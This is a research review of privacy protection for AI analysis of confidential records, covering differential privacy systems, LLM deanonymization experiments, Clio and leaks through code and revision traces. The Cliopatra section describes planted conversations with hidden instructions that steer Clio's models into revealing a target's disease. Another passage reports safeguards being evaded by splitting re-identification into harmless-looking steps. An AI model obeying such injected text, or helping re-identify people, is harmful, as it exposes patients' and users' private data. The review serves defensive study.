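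The main drawback is that the privacy budget doesn't renew. One careless agent could use up in an afternoon what the hospital had meant to last for years, so each project should have its own share.

*DP-MemView* (2026) applies similar bookkeeping to what an agent remembers about its user. When the agent needs a memory to answer a question, the interface gives it either a randomly chosen description from a fixed public list or generic text. The interface keeps a running total of privacy loss for each protected attribute and checks the cap before adding to it. The paper compares this with a filter that lets the model read the raw memory and then deletes sensitive phrases from its answer. Such a filter has no differential privacy guarantee.

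### Systems that combine language models with a guarantee

URANIA, a system from Google, summarises what people use chatbots for. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, designed it as an alternative to Anthropic's Clio, which relies on a language model to leave out private details. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a differentially private program finds the centres of clusters of similar conversations.
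2. The system counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise, and drops clusters that appear too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most common ones.
4. A model writes a summary of each cluster from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so its summary is post-processing and adds nothing to ε. The total ε is the sum of the ε values for the clustering, the cluster sizes and the keyword counts, plus 1 for drawing up the keyword list from the data. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of a million conversations. They measured how many topics in the summaries from a simplified version of Clio also appeared in URANIA's summaries, and used a language model to judge which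 summary of a conversation was better.

| Total ε | Limit on the ratio (e^ε) | Topics covered | URANIA's summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million | 72% | 62% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46% | 65% |
| 8 | 3,000 | 27% | 69% |
| 5 | 148 | 8% | 64% |
| No limit | None | 91% | Not tested |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. When the judge scored each kind of summary separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5, so the preference scores are less encouraging than they look. The loss of topics matters more, because an analyst who wants to know about unusual uses of a chatbot would miss most of them at ε = 5.

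The guarantee covers a single conversation, not a user. At ε = 5, the combined limit for someone with 20 conversations is e^100, which is no limit in practice. Liu and colleagues call protecting all of a user's conversations together an open problem.

Google has since used URANIA to study how people create and edit images with its models. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports the results and states that the summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do. This claim goes beyond what Liu and colleagues proved. The added noise makes a word from only one person's conversation unlikely to become a keyword, but the name of a secret project could become one if hundreds of employees had typed it into the chatbot.

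LAFA, which Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LAFA*, developed, lets people ask questions in ordinary language about data that stay on users' own devices. One example asks for the average salary at a university and the gap between professors and PhD students. One agent splits this into simple questions, a second turns each into a plan, and a third merges the plans so that the system doesn't collect the same data twice. The devices then encrypt their answers, and a server combines them, adds noise and decrypts the result. The order is important because decrypting before adding noise would expose the exact totals. (The paper gets this wrong in its introduction, where it calls adding noise before decryption an error, but its own procedure does exactly that.)

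LAFA produced valid plans for 95–100% of the 20 questions on each of two datasets. The same model, GPT-4, produced valid plans for 10–15% when given a single prompt, or 60–75% when the prompt included a worked example. Ji and colleagues don't state an ε, because LAFA inherits its guarantee from the existing software that carries out the plans. They also didn't measure how accurate the noisy answers were, so the experiment shows that agents can plan such an analysis but not how much the noise reduces accuracy. Merging the plans reduced the average number of times the system added noise from 5.65 to 3.70 per question. Ji and colleagues count this as a saving in computing, but if each addition of noise uses the same ε, it also saves about a third of the privacy budget.

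*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* describes RootGuard, a system for an agent that sends its own user's details to outside services, such as laboratory results to a diagnostic service. If the agent adds noise separately to height, weight and body mass index, the service gets two noisy views of the same facts and can combine them. RootGuard adds noise once to each original value and calculates everything else from the noisy values, so later messages are post-processing.

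The paper tested this on eight medical calculations with data from an American health survey. At a nominal ε of 0.1 per message, RootGuard's final result was off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% when every message got fresh noise. The total budget was larger than 0.1 (0.7 for a calculation with three original values), and RootGuard did better because it could use all of it on those values.

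RootGuard's ε also means something different from the hospital's. It limits how well a service can tell apart two possible values for one user, and the limit loosens as the values get further apart. For haemoglobin, the paper divides the range into steps of 0.013 grams per decilitre. At ε = 0.1 per step, the same output can be up to 148 times as likely under one level as under another 50 steps away. Those levels differ by only 0.65 grams per decilitre, an ordinary difference between two healthy adults. An ε of 0.1 is therefore a much weaker guarantee here than for a count of patients.

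### Mistakes in the program

A differential privacy guarantee holds only if the program that implements it is correct. If a bug halves the noise, for example, the true ε doubles, and the error can't be seen in the output. An AI analyst that writes its own noise-adding code could easily introduce such a bug.

*DPrivBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell if a procedure meets a stated privacy guarantee. In 588 of its 713 questions, the task is to judge whether a textbook method adds enough noise for a particular calculation. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, got 99.5% of these right. Other models did well on the ordinary Laplace mechanism but often failed on related methods. One such method adds noise to the scores of several candidates and reports only which one scored highest. It needs twice the usual noise, but many models judged it by the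 usual amount. Gemini 3 Pro got 64.5% of these questions right, where guessing would get 50%.

The other 125 questions come from research papers. In 83 of them, the privacy guarantee failed, either because Wang and colleagues had introduced an error or for some other reason. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 88% correctly, with an F1 score of 0.829. (F1 combines the share of its approvals that were correct with the share of private algorithms it approved. Always answering "yes" would score about 0.5.) However, 19% of the algorithms it approved were not private, so a hospital that used it as its only reviewer would let some faulty programs through.

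One question altered the parallel composition rule so that each group had to be separate only from the next group in the list. The first and third groups could then contain the same people, whose privacy losses would add up. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the error in one of five attempts, and no other model detected it. Current agents would probably do better, because stronger models have come out since and the test did not allow tools.

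The best precaution is not to let the agent write this part. Wang and colleagues recommend libraries such as OpenDP, whose components experts have checked. The hospital can also test a finished program by running it many times on two datasets that differ by one record. If some result is clearly 1.5 times as common with one dataset as with the other, the program does not meet a claimed ε of 0.1. Passing this test does not prove that the program is free of faults.

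### Accuracy for rare groups

Critics of differential privacy object that it makes statistics about small groups the least accurate. At ε = 1, the count of the hospital's four oldest patients could easily appear in the table as one or seven. Liu and colleagues suspect that URANIA's stricter settings systematically exclude some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, replies that the alternatives are worse. The US Census Bureau tried several methods after it discovered that attackers could reconstruct its 2010 records. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

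The United States is now trying alternatives to noise. The Department of Commerce's June order against noise, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort. Beth Jarosz of Georgetown University told NPR that counties with only a couple of hundred people might get no published data. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), outside researchers who work in the federal research data centres may still use noise in their reports if they state that the views are their own.

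Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports that the first results of the 2025 American Community Survey came out six weeks late, and that the next batch, normally due in December, has no release date. The ban may not be the only cause of the delays, because the survey has also lost its long-time head.

Both noise and suppression leave a doctor with little useful information about a single small group. Noise is clearly better for adding up many small groups, because the errors partly cancel out. If 100 wards each publish a count at ε = 1, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of only 14. If half the wards had suppressed their counts, nobody could calculate the sum.

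Another advantage of noise is that the hospital can publish exactly how it generated the noise without weakening the guarantee. Analysts need this information because, as Lin and Slavković stress, they will be too confident in their results unless they allow for the noise in any later calculation. With the p% rule for dominance, by contrast, offices have to keep p secret.

Surveys are harder to protect with differential privacy. If a respondent has a weight of 3,000, meaning they represent 3,000 people, their record can change an estimated count by 3,000, and the noise has to be 3,000 times as large as for an unweighted count. *The Complexities of Differential Privacy for Survey Data* (Drechsler and Bailie, 2026) lists weights and the methods for filling in missing answers among the issues to consider before statistical agencies could adopt differential privacy as their standard.

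### Facts about groups

Differential privacy does not hide facts that would be just as evident without any one person's record. If 380 of 400 very old patients react badly to a drug, even a noisy table will show it, and anyone who knows that an 87-year-old takes the drug can infer that she probably reacts badly too. Supporters reply that statistics are meant to allow such inferences, and that this one does not breach her confidentiality by the test that Abowd and colleagues applied to the census. *How does differential privacy limit disclosure risk* (2024) quotes a similar point that the statistician Dalenius made in 1977: "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics".

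That is a good answer for large groups, but output screening also has to protect families, wards and firms. The limit for a group is ε times the number of its members, so a guarantee of 0.1 for one person becomes 1 for a ward of ten. If a company's secret is visible in the records of thousands of its customers, a guarantee for each customer does almost nothing to hide it. Such a guarantee also does almost nothing to hide dangerous knowledge about viruses, because that knowledge is not about any person. For secrets of this kind, a checker still has to examine the content of the output.

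### What does a small ε prevent?

*Understanding Differential Privacy* (Sanchez, Domingo-Ferrer and Muralidhar, 2025) argues that even a small ε doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure. It shows that an attacker who knows something about the data can adapt the attack to it, and that the risk for the same ε then varies considerably. It concludes that differential privacy can't guarantee in advance that no disclosure will occur, and that data holders should test the risk in each application.

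ε limits how much one person's record can change an attacker's odds, but not how certain the attacker ends up. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who was already 95% sure of something about a woman can become at most 95.5% sure through her record. The attacker may learn more about her from her relatives' records, which the limit for her own record doesn't cover. Differential privacy therefore doesn't guarantee that nobody will learn anything about her, so it is sensible to test actual attacks as well.

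Sanchez and colleagues also say that above a budget of 4 or 5, differential privacy offers "privacy in name only". By that standard, every setting in URANIA's test fails or is borderline. The formal limit is very weak at those values, but it describes the worst case, and a real attacker may be much less successful.

Nobody has settled which ε is acceptable. Gilbert and Howarth, in *Cutting through the noise*, acknowledge that experts disagree about how much noise privacy requires in practice. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that the field, at least in machine learning, is now mature enough to guide the choice, which people shouldn't treat as an obstacle. The older methods have the same problem, since no calculation shows that a threshold should be ten and not five. But an ε reported alone is easier to misread than a threshold, because it can refer to a person,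 a conversation or a small change in a haemoglobin level. It can also cover one answer or everything a dataset will ever release. A hospital that announces ε = 1 should also say what it protects and which releases it covers.

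## Can written summaries of confidential records be made safe?

Thresholds and noise work only on numbers, and the hospital agent's paragraph about the organ-builder contains none. In a table, the column headings show which attributes the output reveals, and a checker can count the people in each cell. A sentence can mention any attribute, and to judge whether it identifies someone, a checker has to estimate how many people match the description, usually without data such as the number of retired organ-builders living nearby.

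Rewording a summary often doesn't hide who it describes. The agent wrote about "a retired organ-builder in her late eighties who went into liver failure in her second week of treatment". Suppose it changes this to "an elderly woman who once made instruments for churches had a serious liver problem soon after starting the drug". The two versions share few words, but people in the town would still recognise her. To protect her, the agent has to make the description fit more people, for example by writing that "an older patient had a serious liver problem". This leaves out how soon the problem began, which a doctor would want to know.

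Most systems for screening text combine several of these methods: removing direct identifiers, generalising the remaining details, reporting only what a minimum number of people have in common, and having a model try to identify the subject before release.

### Naming people in anonymous interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify the 125 scientists who were interviewed. The interviewer had asked them to describe a recent research project. One model picked out 24 interviews that seemed to discuss published work. A second model searched the web for each publication and rated its confidence in each candidate. It rated its confidence "very high" for a match in seven interviews,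 and Li accepted six of these after checking them by hand.

Some of the six publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee could be. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The models' safeguards didn't stop the attempts because Li had split the work into steps that looked harmless on their own.

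Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their transcripts released, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the interviews with the general workforce, the interviewer had assured people that nobody would attribute their words to them personally. A hospital could not make Anthropic's argument, because its patients never agreed to publication.

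Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish detailed descriptions of their work. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches they could verify (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so Wen and Li could not tell how many people the models missed.

Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They started with 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and linked to web pages about themselves. A model collected facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's interviews, hinting at identifying details instead of stating them. Reviewers removed all personal names. In a separate check, people could not tell the invented interviews from real ones.

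Fifteen configurations of AI models then tried to name the interviewees. Those with web access could make up to ten searches per interview and saw no results from the forum. The best five each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Finding a page that named the right person was harder than recognising the match, which the models did in 91.2% of the cases where such a page appeared in their search results.

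Without web access, three models also named 15% to 28% of the people, using only what they had learned in training. An AI analyst in a secure environment with no internet connection may therefore recognise someone in the records. All three models have open weights, so an attacker can run them without a provider's safeguards.

The models' own confidence ratings make such attacks more practical. For the six strongest configurations with web access, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker could discard the other names and be left with few errors.

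These rates would probably be lower for ordinary patients, because every subject had web pages about them and the interviews drew on those pages. But a neighbour may know things about a patient that aren't on any website.

### Masking and rewriting

Wen and Li also tested protections on 143 interviews that at least one configuration had identified. The table gives averages for twelve configurations.

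| Protection | People correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy | 21.6% |

The masking was done with Presidio, a free Microsoft program that recognises names, places and other standard identifiers. It changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the identifying details were in ordinary words, such as a description of someone's role combined with a project and its dates. After masking, Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models, still named 85.3% of the people. Paraphrasing helped more, but several models could still name about two thirds of them.

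For the fourth method in the table, Wen and Li recorded what the attacking models had searched for, used these records to label the passages that revealed people's identities, and trained a small model to find such passages in new interviews. Deleting these passages removed 2.64% of the text and roughly halved the attackers' success. The approach is promising for hospitals because they could run a model of that size on their own computers.

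False details worked about as well, but they make the text untrue, which defeats the purpose of most research data. Several models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

A privacy instruction does not protect against an outsider, who can leave it out. It is more relevant to an AI analyst, whose operator can include it. The instruction's effect varied widely around the average in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 96.5% to zero, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. Of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in some detail. One gave the person's field, two named institutions and an unusual type of academic post. An AI analyst that followed its instructions in this way would produce text that passes a name filter but still identifies someone.

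Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built an attack into the rewriting itself. Their system, AURA, works as follows:

1. A model with web search reads the interview and lists the kinds of detail that could identify this particular person. AURA adds them to eight standard attributes, such as age, occupation and location.
2. A model tries to infer those attributes from the text and then rewrites it to prevent the inferences. It repeats this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a limit.
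3. AURA compares the result with the original to find which passages had to change. It goes back to the original and replaces only those passages.
4. A model writes several sets of replacements. AURA rules out versions that are still too specific, if it can, and chooses the one that reveals least about the attributes. If two versions reveal equally little, it takes the more useful one.

The test used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews, in which an earlier attack had identified the interviewee or narrowed the candidates to a few people. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewee from each rewritten version. To measure usefulness, Li and colleagues listed 4,758 links between a fact about an interviewee's background and something the person said, and had another model judge how many a reader could still recover.

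| Method | Interviews re-identified (of 53) | Links kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier system with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word changes with differential privacy, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

A version of AURA that protected only the eight standard attributes kept 95.1% of the facts about what people said, but only 75.3% of those about their backgrounds. A reader might learn that someone distrusts AI with statistics, but not that they are a marine biologist close to retirement. This loss is serious for a study that compares professions, though it matters little for a study of opinions in general.

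The differentially private method made the text unusable at its strictest setting. At its loosest setting (ε = 140 per word), attackers re-identified 4 to 10 people and readers could recover 59.3% of the links. AURA did better on both measures.

AURA has no formal guarantee, and 53 interviews are too few to show that it is safe. One of the attackers, Gemini 3 Flash, re-identified nobody in two of the versions, but even if the true rate were 5%, that would happen about 7% of the time in a test of this size. GPT-5.4-mini identified 6 or 7 people in each of the versions in the table, and 9 to 14 in those that protected only the eight standard attributes. Much stronger models have come out since, and anyone with a copy of a published interview can try again with each new model.

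### Summarising groups with Clio

An AI analyst can avoid describing individuals by reporting only what many records have in common. Anthropic's Clio does this for conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in five main stages:

1. Extraction: a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to omit private information.
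2. Clustering: as in Google's URANIA, a program groups answers with similar meanings.
3. Minimum size: the system drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Summary: a model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to leave out private details.
5. Audit: a model reads each description, and the system removes any that it judges to contain private information.

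If the hospital used this method, the organ-builder's case would be too unusual to form its own cluster, but it might join one about older patients with liver problems. Her trade would then appear in the report only if the models at the extraction, summary and audit stages all failed to filter it out.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to such rich text, so they tested the system instead. They had a model rate the privacy of the text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual or a very small group, and 2 means it could identify a particular organisation or community. A score of 3, which they counted as acceptable, means the text might narrow the subject down to a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after extraction. None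 of the final descriptions scored 3 or below.

These results depend on the model that gave the ratings. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, and it rated 98% of them correctly. But they made the unsafe examples by inserting invented private information, such as names, addresses and financial details, into safe descriptions. A model can do well on such a test without being able to tell when several ordinary facts together identify someone.

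The test was also small. Anthropic's cost estimate for Clio assumes 100 conversations per cluster. At that size, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 descriptions. If one description in a hundred leaked something, a sample of 50 would probably contain no leaks.

Clio also misses rare events, since it reports only patterns that many conversations share. A hospital that used it to look for side effects would miss one that affected three patients. Anthropic has the same problem when it looks for misuse of Claude, so for that work it turns off the minimum sizes and the audit, and lets only a few authorised employees see the results.

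### The 2026 pilot

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, three outside teams received Clio's results. They came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, which Anthropic ran on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but no conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people were handing over work that affected others or would be hard to undo.

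Anthropic's staff read every cluster's description before sharing anything. Anthropic says they changed or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the descriptions in each study, mainly because some described how users had got around Claude's safeguards. It also says that the pilot was slow and took a lot of resources. A service that ran hundreds of studies would find it difficult to have people read every description.

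Nobody could read the conversations behind a description, so it was also hard to tell whether the description was accurate. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that poor wording had made them misleading. It also warned researchers that the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, for example by calling ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". The same tendency in a hospital's summaries could damage a ward's reputation without revealing anything true about it.

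Anthropic then gave the descriptions to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to find a leak. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project. Many unrelated people had been using the same tool, and the description had kept some of the tool's distinctive wording.

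Anthropic did not count this as a breach, because the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person, small group or organisation. That judgement is reasonable for public software with many users. But the link shows that distinctive phrases can get past the instructions to the models, the automatic audit and a human reading. A company whose staff all used the same confidential tool would be at greater risk, although the pilot excluded business accounts. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, make the descriptions less likely to keep such phrases, and try the Imperial team's method on its own future releases.

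### Planted conversations

The Imperial team worked only with finished descriptions, but another kind of attacker can try to influence what goes into the system. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how such an attacker could exploit Clio's minimum size.

Suppose an attacker knows someone's age, sex and one symptom, believes this person has asked Claude for medical advice, and wants to learn what disease they have. The minimum cluster size is 50.

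1. The attacker writes a conversation that resembles the target's, using the three known facts.
2. The attacker adds hidden instructions for Clio's models. These tell the first model to pass the text on unchanged, and the summarising model to include any medical history it finds in the cluster.
3. The attacker plants 49 copies through fake accounts.
4. If the target's conversation joins the copies, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio describes it, perhaps including the disease. If no other conversation joins, the cluster stays at 49 and Clio drops it.
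5. The attacker searches the published descriptions for one that fits the target.

The minimum group size is meant to hide the target among 49 other people, but in this attack the attacker supplies the other 49 records. Desfontaines notes in *Research highlight* that privacy researchers have known about this weakness for decades. The attack is new in its use of prompt injection to make the summarising model reveal the one real record.

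Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, without accessing Anthropic's system or any real user's data. They created 100 artificial medical conversations as targets and mixed them with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The table shows the results when the attacker knew age, sex and one symptom. An attacker who guessed the disease from those facts alone would be right 22% of the time.

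| Models running Clio | Right when always guessing | Targets for which a cautious attacker gave an answer | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's highest success figures come from different settings. The 81% figure is for Qwen models and an attacker who always guesses, using another language model to interpret Clio's descriptions. The 65% figure is also for Qwen, but the attacker answers only after finding a matching description that names a disease. Success approaches 100% only with Qwen, when the attacker knows five symptoms and guessing alone would be right half the time.

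The figures for Claude are the most relevant to Anthropic. The 39% includes lucky guesses, so 17% is a better measure of how often Clio revealed the disease. The 100% accuracy in the last column is based on only 17 answers for Claude, so the true rate could be somewhat lower. Still, an attacker who can tell which answers to trust can do more harm than one who is right more often but can't tell which answers are right.

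The auditing model provided no protection. In a further test, with five known symptoms, the attack extracted the disease from 163 clusters across the four families of models. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the highest privacy score, even though the descriptions included details such as age and sex. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor made no difference. The auditor's explanations were that the text contained no names or locations and that the medical details were generic. This is true of each detail separately, but the auditor had no information that the attacker already had a particular person in mind.

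Human reviewers might notice a suspicious description, so Annamalai and colleagues also designed a version of the attack that produces a harmless-looking one. The description reads like a request for help with a paper about a disease, and usually leaves out the patient's age, sex and symptoms. With Claude, this version extracted the disease from 25% of targets, compared with 26% for the ordinary attack when the attacker knew five symptoms. The researchers did not test whether human reviewers would let such descriptions through, but a reviewer with thousands to read would have little reason to examine one like this closely.

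The attack becomes much less effective when Clio analyses more conversations. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attack extracted the disease for 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. In larger collections, the target's conversation is more likely to be put in a different cluster from the planted ones.

### Is planting practical?

Anthropic says an attacker could plant conversations in a study's sample, but that the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sample's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant conversations or what questions the researchers would ask. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a very large number of conversations, form a tight enough cluster, and pass the automatic audit and the human review.

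Annamalai and colleagues answer some of these points. Their results show that the audit does not stop the attack, and the harmless-looking version is meant to get past human reviewers. An attacker can overcome sampling by planting more copies and giving an answer only when the attack has clearly worked. They argue that a system is unsafe if it exposes even a few people, so they consider 2% at 100,000 conversations a serious failure.

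Sampling is still the strongest part of Anthropic's defence. Suppose a study uses one conversation in 100. The attacker would need to plant about 5,000 copies to expect 50 in the sample, and the target's own conversation would have only a 1% chance of being sampled. If the attack worked 2% of the time when it was, the chance of learning the target's disease would be about one in 5,000 per study. Extra copies also make the summarising model less likely to read the target's conversation, because it reads only about 50 conversations from each cluster. With 1,000 planted copies in the cluster, the target's conversation would be among those 50 only about 5% of the time.

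The attacker also has to guess what questions the researchers will ask. Annamalai and colleagues mostly tested one standard question, about what the user had asked for, and wrote their hidden instructions to suit it. A question about the user's mood might not reveal a disease. For a targeted attack on a study like those in the pilot, Anthropic's view seems right. But an attacker who doesn't care whose secrets they learn could plant conversations about many diseases for months, and nobody has measured how well that would work.

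Desfontaines suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic does not share the data publicly. That reason no longer applies to the pilot, because Anthropic has published the exact results the three teams received.

Size and sampling would protect a hospital's records less, because the hospital usually needs to analyse all of its few hundred or few thousand relevant records. Annamalai and colleagues consider systems like Clio inherently unsafe at 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. Planting 49 fake patients would be much harder than opening 49 chatbot accounts, but some records contain text from outside the hospital, such as messages patients send to their doctors. A minimum group size would give little protection if it counted messages instead of verified patients.

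### Writing from fixed categories

Raising the minimum size forces an attacker to plant more conversations, but the attack still works the same way. A stronger defence is to withhold the records' free text from the model that writes the summary. URANIA gives that model only noisy keywords. In a test by Annamalai and colleagues with Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time against URANIA at ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time against URANIA, so a very loose guarantee leaves a good deal of risk. Kairouz, who worked on the test, also helped design URANIA.

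OpenAI's system for studying how people use ChatGPT sorts conversations into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues did not attack this system, but they think it would probably not leak arbitrary text. They warn that rare combinations of categories could still identify people, and that planted conversations could help a small group reach the 100-user minimum.

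A hospital could use fixed categories in a simpler system. Its agent would sort each bad reaction by affected organ, severity and time of onset, and count the patients in each category. A checker would screen the table in the usual way, and a model that had never seen the records would write the paragraph from the approved table. The organ-builder's trade could not appear in the text because there would be no category for it. The report would also omit anything else the hospital had not created a category for, such as a new kind of reaction, and discovering the unexpected is one of the main reasons to have an AI analyst read the notes.

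## What can leak through code, logs, files and trained models?

Fixed categories can keep the organ-builder's trade out of a report, but not out of the script behind it. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the agent's code so that other doctors can repeat the analysis, and the agent has already deleted every name and hospital number. Here is part of its notebook, a file that keeps code and results together (the code and the patients are invented):

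```
1  df = pd.read_csv("/home/mkaur/liver/st_annes_hostel/patients.csv")
2  # Left out the highest reading: his transplant failed in March
3  df = df[df.bilirubin < 400]
4  who = (df.age > 85) & (df.trade == "organ-builder")
5  df.loc[who, "alcohol_units"] = 30
6  df.head(1)

   age  sex  trade  alcohol_units  reaction
   52   M    vet    4              yes
```

The last two lines are a result the notebook saved when the agent ran line 6. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver fails.

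| Part | What a reader can learn | Would a pattern search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| File path (line 1) | The patients came from St Anne's hostel | Yes, because paths have a standard form |
| Comment (line 2) | A man in the study had a transplant that failed in March | No, someone has to read it |
| Filter (line 4) | The data include an organ-builder over 85 | No, someone has to know that she is the only one |
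| Correction (line 5) | She drinks 30 units of alcohol a week | No, 30 looks like any other number |
| Saved result (line 6) | A 52-year-old vet drinks 4 units a week and reacted badly | Yes, `head` is a standard command for showing records |

A pattern search is a program that looks for text of a known form, such as a postcode or a file path. It can't distinguish the 30 in line 5, which is a fact about a patient, from the 85 in line 4, which is only an age limit. Lines 2 and 3 disclose more together than separately, because together they show that the man's reading was at least 400. The correction discloses more than the original file would, because the file had the wrong value and the agent typed in the true one.

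### By-products of an analysis

Besides its results, an analysis produces material that nobody plans to publish. *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants* (Smith, Roff and Brown, 2026) describes how this material leaks. The guide is for ecologists and fisheries scientists, who hold records such as where each boat made its catch or where an endangered species nests. Many of them now write code with assistants that run on an AI company's servers.

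When a program fails, its error message often includes the value that caused the problem. In one of the guide's examples, the message reports a duplicate entry and includes the vessel's name. An agent has to read the message to fix the fault, so the name goes to the AI company. Data also goes to the company when an agent prints the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded properly. The researcher may not know that an assistant is running, because a line in a start-up file can connect the statistical language R to an AI company every time R opens.

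Agents can also publish files. Many researchers share code through GitHub, a website that stores projects and their past versions. An agent that uploads a whole project folder may include the raw data, a cached copy of the session or a notebook full of results. The guide shows an agent asking for permission to add a data file to a project's history, and one of the options would have let the agent add any file to any project from then on without asking.

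The guide considers accidental transmission the main realistic threat for most researchers. It gives advice but reports no measurements, including of how often this happens. People have made the same mistake without an agent. Smith and colleagues cite a March 2026 Guardian report that approved UK Biobank researchers had accidentally published participants' data on GitHub along with their code. One participant could be re-identified from a month and year of birth and the date of a single operation.

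Even with a local model, the logs contain the error messages and printed rows. If the hospital sends a log to a software supplier to get a fault fixed, that log is an output and needs the same check as a table.

### Traces of deleted material

Files can also retain deleted content. A word-processor document may keep tracked changes and old comments. A project on GitHub keeps every earlier version, so deleting a data file from the latest one does not remove it from the history. Language models often describe their own edits, which can reveal the details they were told to remove. For example, if the checker tells the hospital's agent to take out the organ-builder, the new report might include the note "Removed the retired organ-builder with liver failure, as requested".

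Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such a statement a revision trace. They first searched three public collections of chatbot conversations and found 26,753 in which a user had asked for a revision. The reply contained a trace in 8.8% of them. Traces were much more common when the user asked to remove something. In the largest collection, they appeared in 36.8% of replies to these requests, compared with 5.4% when the user asked to replace one thing with another.

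Zhang and colleagues built a test with 100 tasks to measure how much a stranger could learn from a trace, which real conversations don't show. The tasks covered messages, business briefs, summaries of restricted documents, data analysis reports and software. In the main condition, a user asked for an item and later withdrew it. Six models did each task, both in an ordinary chat and as agents that could search a folder of files. The test assumed that the recipient would get the whole reply, and another model tried to work out the withdrawn item from that reply alone.

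| Protection | Chat: traces | Chat: item recovered | Agent: traces | Agent: item recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 13.7% | 50.3% | 13.4% |
| The more effective of two privacy instructions | 32.9% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| Sending only the document itself | 5.5% | 0.6% | 18.0% | 2.9% |
| Deleting sentences that a program marks as traces | 10.2% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 3.1% |

Most traces were harmless because they revealed only what kind of item had been removed, or that something had changed. Personal information was recovered more often than average, in 18.7% of cases. No password or other credential was recoverable, although about half of the replies mentioned removing one. For data analysis reports, where the withdrawn item was a finding, agents left a trace in 23.5% of replies.

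Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that the traces cause the leak. When they deleted the trace sentences from 1,239 replies, the number that gave away the item fell from 303 to 24. Deleting an unrelated sentence of similar length only reduced it to 293. Traces appeared in 35.6% of replies when the user said from the start that the item should stay out, compared with 64.6% in matched tasks where the user had first asked for it. It is therefore better to tell an agent what to omit before it writes than to correct it afterwards.

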